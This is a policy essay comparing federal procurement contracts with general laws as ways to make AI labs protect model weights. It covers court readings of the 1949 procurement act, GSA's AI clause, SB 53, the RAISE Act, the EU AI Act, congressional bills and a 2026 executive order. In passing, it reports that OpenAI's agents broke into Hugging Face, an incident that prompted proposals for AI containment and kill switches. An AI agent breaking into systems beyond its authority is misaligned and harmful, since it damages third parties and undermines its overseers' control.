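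Judge Britt Grant, who wrote that opinion, read the act as letting agencies describe what they need and set "specific, output-related standards" for it. They may add restrictive conditions only when necessary to meet those needs or when authorized by law. Each extra condition shuts out some bidders, and the act aims for open competition. A health rule for the workforce, applied to nearly every contract whatever the agency was buying, went beyond what the act allows. Grant added that courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

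She also thought the D.C. Circuit had gone wrong after *Kahn* by treating the act's purpose as a source of power. The Sixth Circuit agreed, and wrote that the government was searching "for power in a powerless provision". An earlier panel of the same court had said that the act promotes an efficient system of purchasing, not the efficiency of the contractors themselves.

A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed, holding that Biden "was justified in concluding" that vaccinated contractors would promote economy and efficiency (opinion on FindLaw). The Ninth Circuit vacated that ruling after Biden ended the mandate in 2023, so it is no longer precedent. The end of the mandate also removed the obvious occasion for the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. *Kahn* still supports a president relying on the 1949 act in Washington, but in Georgia or Ohio he would probably have to show a closer link between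 the rule and the purchase.

### Is a lab's security part of what the government buys?

An agency can require protection for its own data and its own copy of a model without relying on *Kahn*. Those protections are features of the product, so even Grant's reading allows them.

The same weights on the lab's commercial servers are a slightly harder case. A thief who copies them there can search them for weaknesses to use against the agency. Protecting every copy is therefore relevant to the quality of the one the agency bought, and a court following Grant could reasonably accept the term. The agency would have a stronger case if it recorded this reason when drafting the clause.

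The stricter reading is a real obstacle to a clause that covers all of a lab's researchers and all its unreleased models. Such a clause starts to resemble the vaccine rule, which also set a baseline for people regardless of what the agency was buying. The Pentagon can argue that it needs the clause because it expects to use the next model soon and someone could sabotage that model during training. An agency that buys a chatbot to draft letters would struggle to explain why it needs to know who can enter a training cluster.

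A president could instead argue that a stolen model would cost the government money, because agencies would have to defend their networks against whoever had it. This argument closely resembles the one about inflation in *Kahn*, and the D.C. Circuit might well accept it. That court later upheld the rule on workplace notices even though it admitted there was a fairly obvious case that the rule would raise the government's costs. Grant would probably reject the argument, because the harm comes from the theft, not from anything wrong with what the agency bought.

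A security rule for frontier developers would be easier to defend on scale than the vaccine mandate, because it would directly affect a handful of companies rather than tens of millions of workers. But a court might still see a rule that delayed the most valuable products in the economy by several months as a decision of vast economic significance.

An agency avoids most of this trouble by putting a security term into one purchase and tying it to what that purchase needs. The agency is then using its ordinary power to specify what it buys, and the president doesn't have to claim authority under the 1949 act. This is legally the safest way to impose security on a lab, but it also gives the public the least chance to see or discuss the term beforehand.

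### When does the public get to comment?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to invite comments on new regulations but not on contract terms, because it exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" (5 U.S.C. 553(a)(2)).

Congress filled part of the gap with a separate purchasing statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707. It covers purchasing policies, regulations, procedures and forms that have a significant effect outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. These generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the government publishes them for comment.

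The government can skip the wait if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make waiting impracticable. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the trial judge in that vaccine case found no such urgency, even though the government was responding to a pandemic. By that standard, officials would have trouble calling a weakness in the labs' defenses urgent if they had known about it for years, but they would have a much better case in the week after someone stole a model.

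Agencies can also move faster by issuing a deviation, which is permission to depart from the standard purchasing rules for a contract or a whole class of contracts. Tillipman notes that deviations and interim guidance can take effect before the regulations are updated. For the vaccine mandate, members of the council that writes the FAR urged agencies on September 30, 2021, to issue deviations so that contracting officers could begin using the new clause by October 15.

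The council's sample clause required contractors to obey all the task force's guidance, including answers to "Frequently Asked Questions", as amended during the contract. Contractors that signed it agreed to rules that officials could change by editing a web page. An AI security clause could reasonably use the same device, because attackers improve and fixed terms go out of date. But when a lab signed, neither it nor the public would know everything the clause would later require. A fairer version would give labs notice of each change and a chance to object before it became binding.

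President Trump has also used deviations this way. In March 2026 he issued Executive Order 14398, which told agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity programs, and GSA added it to its contract rules by class deviation. Tillipman reports that the administration's campaign against such programs has led to lawsuits over what the government may demand as a condition of a contract. Their outcome could matter to AI labs, even though the lawsuits concern a very different subject.

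### GSA's AI clause

In March 2026 GSA proposed a clause for companies that sell AI through its Schedules, which are long-term contracts that federal agencies use to order commercial products. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was labeled a "deviation" and would have gone into every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities.

The draft clause would have required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and disclose the AI systems they used, and it would have overridden vendors' terms, according to the law blog Subject to Inquiry (2026). It would also have barred models from refusing government requests because of their makers' policies, the issue that had just ended Anthropic's work for the Pentagon.

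GSA did not use formal rulemaking. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that GSA released the clause on March 6 as part of a routine update to the Schedules, with a very short comment period. The original deadline was March 20. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that after companies complained, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and removed the clause from that update.

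Existing contractors would also have been affected. BuildSmart (2026), a blog of the law firm Bradley, warned in April that GSA would send them all the same modification, with 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. Accepting would be a form of consent, but without negotiation, and a small company that depends on the Schedules could hardly refuse.

On June 17 GSA published a new draft in the Federal Register and gave the public until August 3 to comment. It also held a listening session in July, to which it invited academics and individual practitioners as well as companies, according to Alston & Bird. The new version was considerably narrower:

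- It applies only when a large language model processes government data, and it exempts AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026).
- It protects trade secrets from the documentation duties and gives a contractor written notice and time to fix a problem before GSA can end the contract for a breach (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)).
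- It passes its duties down the whole supply chain, including to model developers that never signed the main contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out.

PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the clause's protection for companies' intellectual property but called its flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who often have no contract with the companies that use their models. PSC also asked GSA to phase the clause in.

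GSA has said it may adopt the clause by deviation, by formal rulemaking or by both (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. If GSA chooses a deviation, its months of consultation will have been largely voluntary, and a future administration in a hurry could skip them.

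The comments clearly changed the clause, which is a reason to ask for them. But contractors and their lawyers had the most to gain from commenting, and they asked for narrower duties. GSA's clause also mostly protects the government's data, so it would do little to secure model weights. The wider public, which would suffer if someone stole a dangerous model, had no particular reason to comment.

### How the "Unbiased AI" order reached subcontractors

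GSA's clause is still a draft, but another AI rule from the White House is already in contracts. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set truthfulness and political neutrality as principles for the language models that agencies buy.

The White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order in a December 2025 memo, M-26-04. Agencies had to get enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complied (Fox Rothschild, 2025). They also had to include the principles in new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies (McCarter & English, 2026).

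The Energy Department issued its version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on May 8, nine and a half months after the order. It is a letter to the department's contracting officers with a ready-made clause attached, and it took effect the same day. The letter describes itself as "mandatory Department-wide procurement policy", which sounds like the kind of document Section 1707 covers, but it doesn't mention a comment period.

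The clause requires the contractor to warn the department before making material changes to a model's architecture, training data or safety policies if they could affect the answers the government gets. On request, the contractor must describe the hidden instructions that shape the model's behavior and the tests it ran before release. It must also check its compliance every year. If it falls short, the department can set a deadline for repairs, then withhold payment, switch off particular features or record the failure in the company's performance history. Subcontractors at every tier must accept the clause too.

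Security officials could copy much of this. A clause modeled on it might require a lab to give notice before it moves model weights to a new data center, describe its access controls on request, and repeat a security test every year. The graduated penalties would also suit such a clause.

The clause exempts AI used as part of a national security system, although the letter encourages officials to follow it for those systems too. It also exempts, for now, the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories, because the rules were too complicated to apply to research. A security clause with the same exemptions would miss some of the places where a stolen or sabotaged model could do the most damage.

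The "Unbiased AI" clause is on firmer legal ground than a broad security clause would be, because it concerns the answers the agency is paying for. Even on Grant's reading, an agency can ask for a model that tells the truth. (Whether the government can define political neutrality fairly is another matter, and a company might object that the clause interferes with its speech.)

### What Congress can authorize

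The courts that blocked the vaccine mandate agreed that Congress can impose conditions on contractors that a president cannot impose alone, which helps advocates of contract rules. The Eleventh Circuit's examples included the minimum wage for workers on federal service contracts and the 2018 law on supply chain risk, which the Pentagon later used against Anthropic.

Section 1513 belongs on that list. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards into its AI contracts, so defending those standards doesn't depend on a broad reading of "economy" and "efficiency". A lab could still argue that a particular requirement went beyond the statute, for instance if the Pentagon applied it to a model it had not acquired. But the lab could no longer claim that the Pentagon had no authority to regulate how labs protect their weights.

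This legal support covers only the Pentagon. To put the same terms in Energy Department or Treasury contracts, the president would still have to rely on the 1949 act, agency-by-agency purchases or some other statute.

Section 1513 also leaves open how much say the public gets. If the Pentagon amends the DFARS, it will normally have to publish the change and allow 60 days for comments. Independent security researchers could then point out that the draft ignored the risk from a lab's own staff. But the statute also allows "other similar action", and the Pentagon could try to use that phrase to write the standards directly into its agreements with the labs. Congress would still have authorized the rules, but the public might not see them until after the labs had signed.

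## What would a general security law do that a contract cannot?

A general security law applies to a lab that has never sold anything to the government, and still applies to a lab that loses its contracts. California, New York and the European Union have laws like this, and members of Congress proposed several in 2026. But most of them require a lab to publish a security plan without setting how strong the security must be, so a well-written contract could require more.

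### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe their cybersecurity practices for stopping anyone, inside or outside the company, from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. A lab that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

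SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A lab could publish a plan that would stop only amateurs, follow it carefully and comply with the law. Anthropic conceded in August that its safeguards did not cover state hackers with novel attacks, and this was compatible with SB 53. Publication still has some value because researchers and customers can read the plan and the state can fine a lab for breaking it.

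The reporting duty has a larger gap. A lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied a model and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report it.

California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much roughly every ten minutes at its current annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

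New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies of the same size to publish similar frameworks. Labs will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the amended act borrows heavily from California's definitions, a theft that injures nobody probably goes unreported there too.

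New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee the labs. The office can write regulations, so it could strengthen some requirements without waiting for the legislature.

These laws require little of labs, partly because stricter bills did not pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

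### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a real security standard. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and has stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, whereas SB 53 requires a lab only to describe its protections.

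A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Under its chapter on safety and security, a lab that signs must set a security goal covering at least insiders and hackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly RAND's SL3. The chapter asks for:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and encryption of the weights;
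- background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights;
- independent outside reviews of the lab's security.

A lab can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one is hurt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and outside reviews have put both at or just below SL3, so the standard is demanding enough to matter. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that its security is adequate, whereas a lab that refuses a contract term has no remaining duty to meet.

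Outsiders learn less in Europe than in California. A lab sends its full framework to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to manage the risks.

The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, but the Commission would use the previous year's actual sales, which were lower. The Commission can also restrict a model or make the developer withdraw it from the market.

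The EU still has trouble with the most serious attackers. The code tells signatories to consider "other expected threat actors", which for a leading lab should include foreign intelligence services. But each lab sets its own security goal first, and the AI Office then has to argue that the goal is too low. The AI Office would also need people who can judge whether a lab could keep out state hackers, and the Pentagon would have trouble finding such people too.

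### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its core is close to SB 53. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework that includes information on how they prevent unauthorized changes to or transfers of nonpublic model weights. Like SB 53, the draft sets no minimum level of security. The only item in its table of contents specifically about the security of weights and data centers is a report.

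The draft improves on California's law in two ways. It would treat any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, and labs would have 15 days to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The duty would apply to labs with at least $50 million in revenue, so it would cover smaller labs too. S. 4656, Gillibrand's bill for Pentagon contractors, would set a 72-hour deadline.

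The draft would also require a large developer to hire an independent auditor, licensed by the center, twice a year. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. CMMC was supposed to provide this kind of outside check, but the Pentagon suspended those checks in July.

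The audits have weak points. The lab would choose its own auditor, as companies choose their accountants. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and that test favors a lab that expects its model to cure diseases. The draft lists fines for skipping an audit, obstructing the auditor or misleading the government afterward, but none for failing to make a repair the auditor recommended.

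The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A year of noncompliance could cost $365 million, about 0.7 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The draft also protects employees who report violations, with reinstatement and double back pay if an employer retaliates. It would not give them a share of the penalty, which the False Claims Act offers to people who report dishonest contractors.

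The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bar on state laws would begin when the act took effect, but labs would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks and the center would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. In the meantime, labs could be free of the state duties without yet owing the federal ones, depending on how courts divided "development" from what happens after a model's release. The federal requirements and the bar on state laws would both lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, so the frameworks and audits might be mandatory for only two years.

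Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrides so much state law. His view depends on what states would otherwise do. SB 53 is currently weaker than the draft on stolen weights, so for security alone, the main reason to keep state law is that states could strengthen it.

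### What has moved since June

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It keeps the published frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

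The new bill would override state rules on three specific functions, whereas the June draft would have blocked state regulation of model development in general, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post comparing the two texts. This narrower scope answers part of Bullock's objection.

The bill arrived days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the break-in influenced lawmakers' next proposals. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act in an emergency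 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). A kill switch would help with a model that is misbehaving on its developer's own computers, but not with a copy that someone has already stolen.

On June 25, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's proposal to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Any federal security law would need an office like this to run it, but creating the office would not require a lab to protect anything.

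By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the delay to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. None of the bills had become law by early December.

### Warner's bill

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health.

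The bill requires very little of a lab's own security. A new board of officials and outside experts would write best practices, including recommendations on cybersecurity and on measuring the risk from employees, but labs would not have to follow them. Labs and others could voluntarily report incidents to a public database that would not name those affected. If someone stole a model's weights, the lab would have no duty under this bill to tell anyone. The bill would also put a copy of every leading model's weights in one more place, although the NSA is presumably better at guarding secrets than the labs are.

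The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, with no stated maximum. A developer would first get seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. The penalty clause counts the days on which a model is available without "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. This is a drafting problem because a lab could hand over its model on time and still be waiting for the guidance.

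Under one part of Warner's bill, the NSA would run a pilot program for at least three years to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies, but only those that provide AI or its infrastructure to federal agencies. A lab that sells nothing to the government would not receive this intelligence, though it might be of just as much interest to foreign spies. The program also could not set security standards.

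### The six tests

The table applies the six tests from the scholarship on government by contract. The contract column describes an agreement with good security terms, which the Pentagon may or may not have with any lab.

| Test | Pentagon contract | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Great American AI Act draft | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Labs that sign, and some suppliers | Labs above 10²⁶ operations; main duties start above $500 million in revenue | Labs with models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Labs above 10²⁶ operations; incident reports above $50 million in revenue, security plans above $500 million | Labs that release a model with dangerous abilities |
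| Real consent | Labs can refuse, but may face retaliation | Not needed | Not needed for the Act; the code is optional | Not needed | Not needed |
| Publicity | Terms mostly secret | Law and labs' plans are public, with redactions | Law and code are public; most plans go only to the regulator | Law and plans public; audit reports exempt from FOIA | Public list of models and anonymous incidents |
| Participation | Usually none | Legislators vote | Legislators voted; companies and outside experts contributed to the code | Congress votes; public can comment on regulations | Congress votes; outside experts join the board |
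| Enforceability | Inspections if agreed; withheld payment; triple damages for false claims | State attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | European Commission; up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Audits twice a year; up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $100,000 a day, only for breaking the NSA access rule |
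| Durability | Ends with the contract | Until the state repeals it or Congress overrides it | Until the EU changes it | Main duties lapse after three years | No expiry date, except for the pilot program |

The laws' greatest strengths are that they are public and open to participation. Anyone can read SB 53 and testify about a change to it, which nobody outside the negotiations could do with OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The contract can be more enforceable than the state laws. If the Pentagon had paid out a full $200 million because of a false security certificate, triple damages could in theory reach $600 million. But actual settlements with defense contractors have been far smaller, and the Pentagon would first have to discover the lie.

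### Where a contract can demand more

The clearest advantage of a contract is the level of security it can require. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to give the most capable AI protection similar to that of national security systems. None of the American laws and bills above requires security close to that level. A contract could also specify access controls in detail, and officials wouldn't need a new power to inspect the lab because it would have agreed to inspections.

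A contract can also put sensitive requirements in a classified annex. A legislature would have to publish and debate them, giving hackers advance warning. A regulatory agency could act faster than a legislature but would normally still have to publish the rule.

Statutes are also slow to change. Under the June draft, the center's director would start sending Congress suggestions for updated definitions by January 2028, which Congress would then have to act on. The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Labs released several generations of models in that time. The RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after its signing. By contrast, a contracting officer can add a new requirement to the next agreement, or offer money to add it to the current one.

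Contracts compare more favorably with legislation when the comparison involves a single agreement. CMMC, which was also a contract scheme, has taken longer than SB 53 did. The Pentagon has also had no finished AI framework to put in its agreements, so the high standard in Section 1513 is still a plan, while SB 53's low standard has been in force for almost a year.

Legislators could close much of the gap by setting a security level in law and letting an agency define the details. For instance, a statute could require labs above a certain size to protect their weights against state hackers by a fixed date. The NSA and the standards center would then update the technical requirements every year. The AI Act and its code already work a little like this. Passing such a law would be politically difficult because every lab would have to meet a standard that, by Anthropic's account, none meets today.

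### What only a general law can reach

The most obvious benefit of a general law is that it can cover developers that contracts do not. Meta was in neither group of labs with announced Pentagon agreements, but it is large enough to fall under SB 53, and its models are on the EU market. Mistral, a French developer, has no reason to accept American contract terms, but EU law applies to it directly.

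But a general law reaches a lab like Safe Superintelligence only if its drafters plan for it. The startup escapes the main duties of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the June draft because it lacks the revenue, and it escapes the EU Act and Warner's 21-day rule as long as it releases nothing. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a better test. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, which could include a lab with no sales. Later amendments replaced this with the revenue test, which spares small companies the paperwork, but a model can be worth stealing before it has earned any money.

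A general law also still applies after a contract ends. SB 53 covered Anthropic even after the Pentagon canceled its agreements with the company, so California could still have fined Anthropic if it had broken its published security plan the next day. However, SB 53 would probably not have required a report when contractors at data-labeling firms misused Anthropic's models in April, because they took no weights and injured nobody.

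Finally, a law is harder for a new president to undo. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on how they protected their weights. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He also revoked the 1965 order on job discrimination by federal contractors, but the Civil Rights Act still forbids those companies to discriminate, because only Congress can repeal a statute. The next president could not cancel Section 1513 either, but could make the Pentagon's framework much weaker.

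A president can also leave a statute unenforced. The June draft partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal law if they have signed up to receive the labs' reports. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a favored lab could file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

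## Have contract rules led to general laws or taken their place?

Supporters often see contract rules as a stopgap that lets the government test a standard on its suppliers before Congress extends it to everyone. Critics argue that lawmakers feel less pressure to write a rule for other companies once the government's own suppliers follow one. In the United States, some contract rules have led to general laws and others have taken their place, usually for reasons that had little to do with the contracts.

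### Wages and hours in the 1930s

The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936 required companies with federal supply contracts worth more than $10,000 to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their industry, pay extra for overtime and employ no children. In 1938, the Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, limited working hours and banned most child labor in companies that made goods for interstate commerce, whether or not they sold to the government.

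The contract rule came first because the Supreme Court was likely to strike down a general one. In 1935 the Court struck down the law behind the Roosevelt administration's industry codes on pay and hours. Frances Perkins, the Labor Secretary, already had two replacement bills ready, one general and one limited to government suppliers. The narrower bill was safer, since even a hostile Court would probably let the government choose whom it bought from. Roosevelt signed it in June 1936, the same month the Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women. The Court changed course in the spring of 1937, and Congress passed the general law the next year.

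Walsh-Healey did not weaken the demand for a general law, but it probably didn't create it. Its backers had wanted both laws from the start and had a bill for the general one ready when the Supreme Court stopped blocking such laws. Disagreement in Congress and the president's dislike of regulation, rather than the courts, are holding back a security law for AI labs, and contract terms can't remove either obstacle.

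Companies had little say over how the government applied the contract rule. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that steel companies could not sue over a minimum wage set under Walsh-Healey, because nobody has a right to sell to the government. Congress didn't give them a way to challenge these decisions until 1952.

### The ban on job discrimination

In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led the sleeping car porters' union, threatened to march tens of thousands of Black workers on Washington to protest their exclusion from defense jobs. President Roosevelt responded with Executive Order 8802, which banned racial discrimination in the defense industry, required a clause against it in defense contracts and set up a committee to hear complaints. Randolph then called off the march.

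Critics of contract rules fear this result, in which a limited measure meets an urgent demand just well enough to reduce the pressure for a general law. After the war, supporters asked Congress for a permanent committee with power over private employers generally. Southern senators filibustered the bill, and the wartime committee closed in 1946. Later presidents kept a discrimination ban in government contracts, but for years enforced it mostly through persuasion. Congress did not outlaw job discrimination by private employers in general until the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 23 years after Roosevelt's order.

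The civil rights movement finally pushed Congress to act, above all through the protests of 1963 and the public's reaction to the violence against protesters. The contract orders may have helped indirectly by giving officials practice in handling complaints. By 1964 about two dozen states had also passed fair employment laws, often with commissions that resembled the wartime committee.

In 1965 President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 required more of government contractors than the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required of other employers. Larger contractors had to write plans for hiring and promoting more minority workers, and later women, and Labor Department officials could review the plans. Those duties ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Contractors' duties toward disabled workers and veterans survived because Congress had written them into laws in the 1970s, though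 they too apply only to companies that sell to the government. A contract rule can therefore outlast a president who opposes it without becoming a general law, as long as Congress has ordered it. Section 1513 is also a contract rule ordered by Congress.

### Cloud services and connected devices

FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, began with a White House budget office memo in December 2011. Until then, several agencies might each review the same cloud product from scratch. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor checks the product against a public list of controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022, with an expiry date five years later. It still applies only to cloud services that federal agencies use, so a company that sells only to banks and hospitals doesn't have to follow it.

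FedRAMP never became a general law because nobody designed it to be one. It solved a problem agencies had with their own purchasing, and the 2022 statute made that solution more secure and efficient. It did produce, among other things, a public baseline and a group of trained assessors, and states have since set up a similar program for their own purchases. But no large group outside government was asking Congress to give everyone the same protection.

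The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 began as a response to an October 2016 attack in which hackers used a huge number of hijacked cameras, routers and other connected devices to knock major websites offline for hours. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords. The next year Senators Mark Warner and Cory Gardner proposed requiring companies that sold such devices to the government to promise basic protections, such as software that could be updated. They hoped that federal purchasing would also make devices sold to other buyers more secure.

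The version that passed in 2020 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security standards for the devices agencies use. From December 2022 it barred agencies from buying devices that would prevent them from meeting those standards, though officials could grant waivers. No general federal law has followed. California had already passed a law covering devices sold to anyone in the state, and Britain and the European Union later wrote general rules.

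The theft of model weights is more like the hijacking of cameras than like low wages. Workers earning 20 cents an hour knew it, and wanted a raise whether or not their factory sold to the army. Owners of hijacked cameras usually didn't notice, because the cameras kept working while being used to attack someone else. The people who would suffer from a stolen AI model are just as scattered, and most will not know about the theft until someone uses the model against them, so they are unlikely to organize the way Randolph's porters did. But AI incidents get far more attention than insecure cameras ever have, and the break-in at Hugging Face influenced lawmakers' proposals within weeks.

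### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until August 1 to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners.

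The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to Tillipman, that sentence remains from a dispute about an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days of access. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly objected by phone, and the White House called off the signing. Trump signed the shorter version 12 days later. Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created a permit scheme, because it did not rely on any statute that would allow one.

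The order does little for the security of the labs. Its opening section includes the aim of protecting American AI from theft by adversaries, but the framework is for testing what a model can do to other people's computers. Its conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's own access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies secure data centers and AI technology. This help is also cooperative and sets no minimum standard. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

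The government had already been testing frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or its predecessor, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then the center had completed more than 40 assessments. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after Trump signed the order, officials told the center to stop publishing its results while they carried out the order. Tillipman thinks the order moved the key decision from a civilian office with publicly announced agreements to an intelligence agency with a secret threshold. But the Congressional Research Service says the center's agreements also did not provide for public transparency about testing, and they left out some frontier labs.

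### Why the labs welcomed the order

Within days of the order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership in AI.

The labs had several reasons to agree besides the argument that a voluntary scheme makes a mandatory one unnecessary. Tillipman notes that the framework's terms had not been written yet and that participating companies would help write them. The labs also sell to the government and want to sell more, and they had just watched the Pentagon try to shut Anthropic out of federal business over one contract term. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that China doesn't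 care about that.

Taking part also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to get closer security help from defense and civilian agencies, but also more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. In late June, three weeks after praising the government's review as voluntary, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

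### From voluntary to a condition of sale

A lab that wants federal business may eventually have to take part in the June order's framework. Tillipman describes three ways this could happen, from the most formal and visible to the least. Congress could set a public requirement, like Section 508, that agencies buy frontier models only from labs that take part. The president could have officials write participation into a contract clause, as they did with the "Unbiased AI" principles. Or a single agency could give bidders credit for taking part without announcing a general rule.

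The order's disclaimer would not prevent any of this, because it rules out requiring a license to release a model and does not cover what agencies may ask of their suppliers. A lab could still refuse an agency's terms and sell its model to everyone else.

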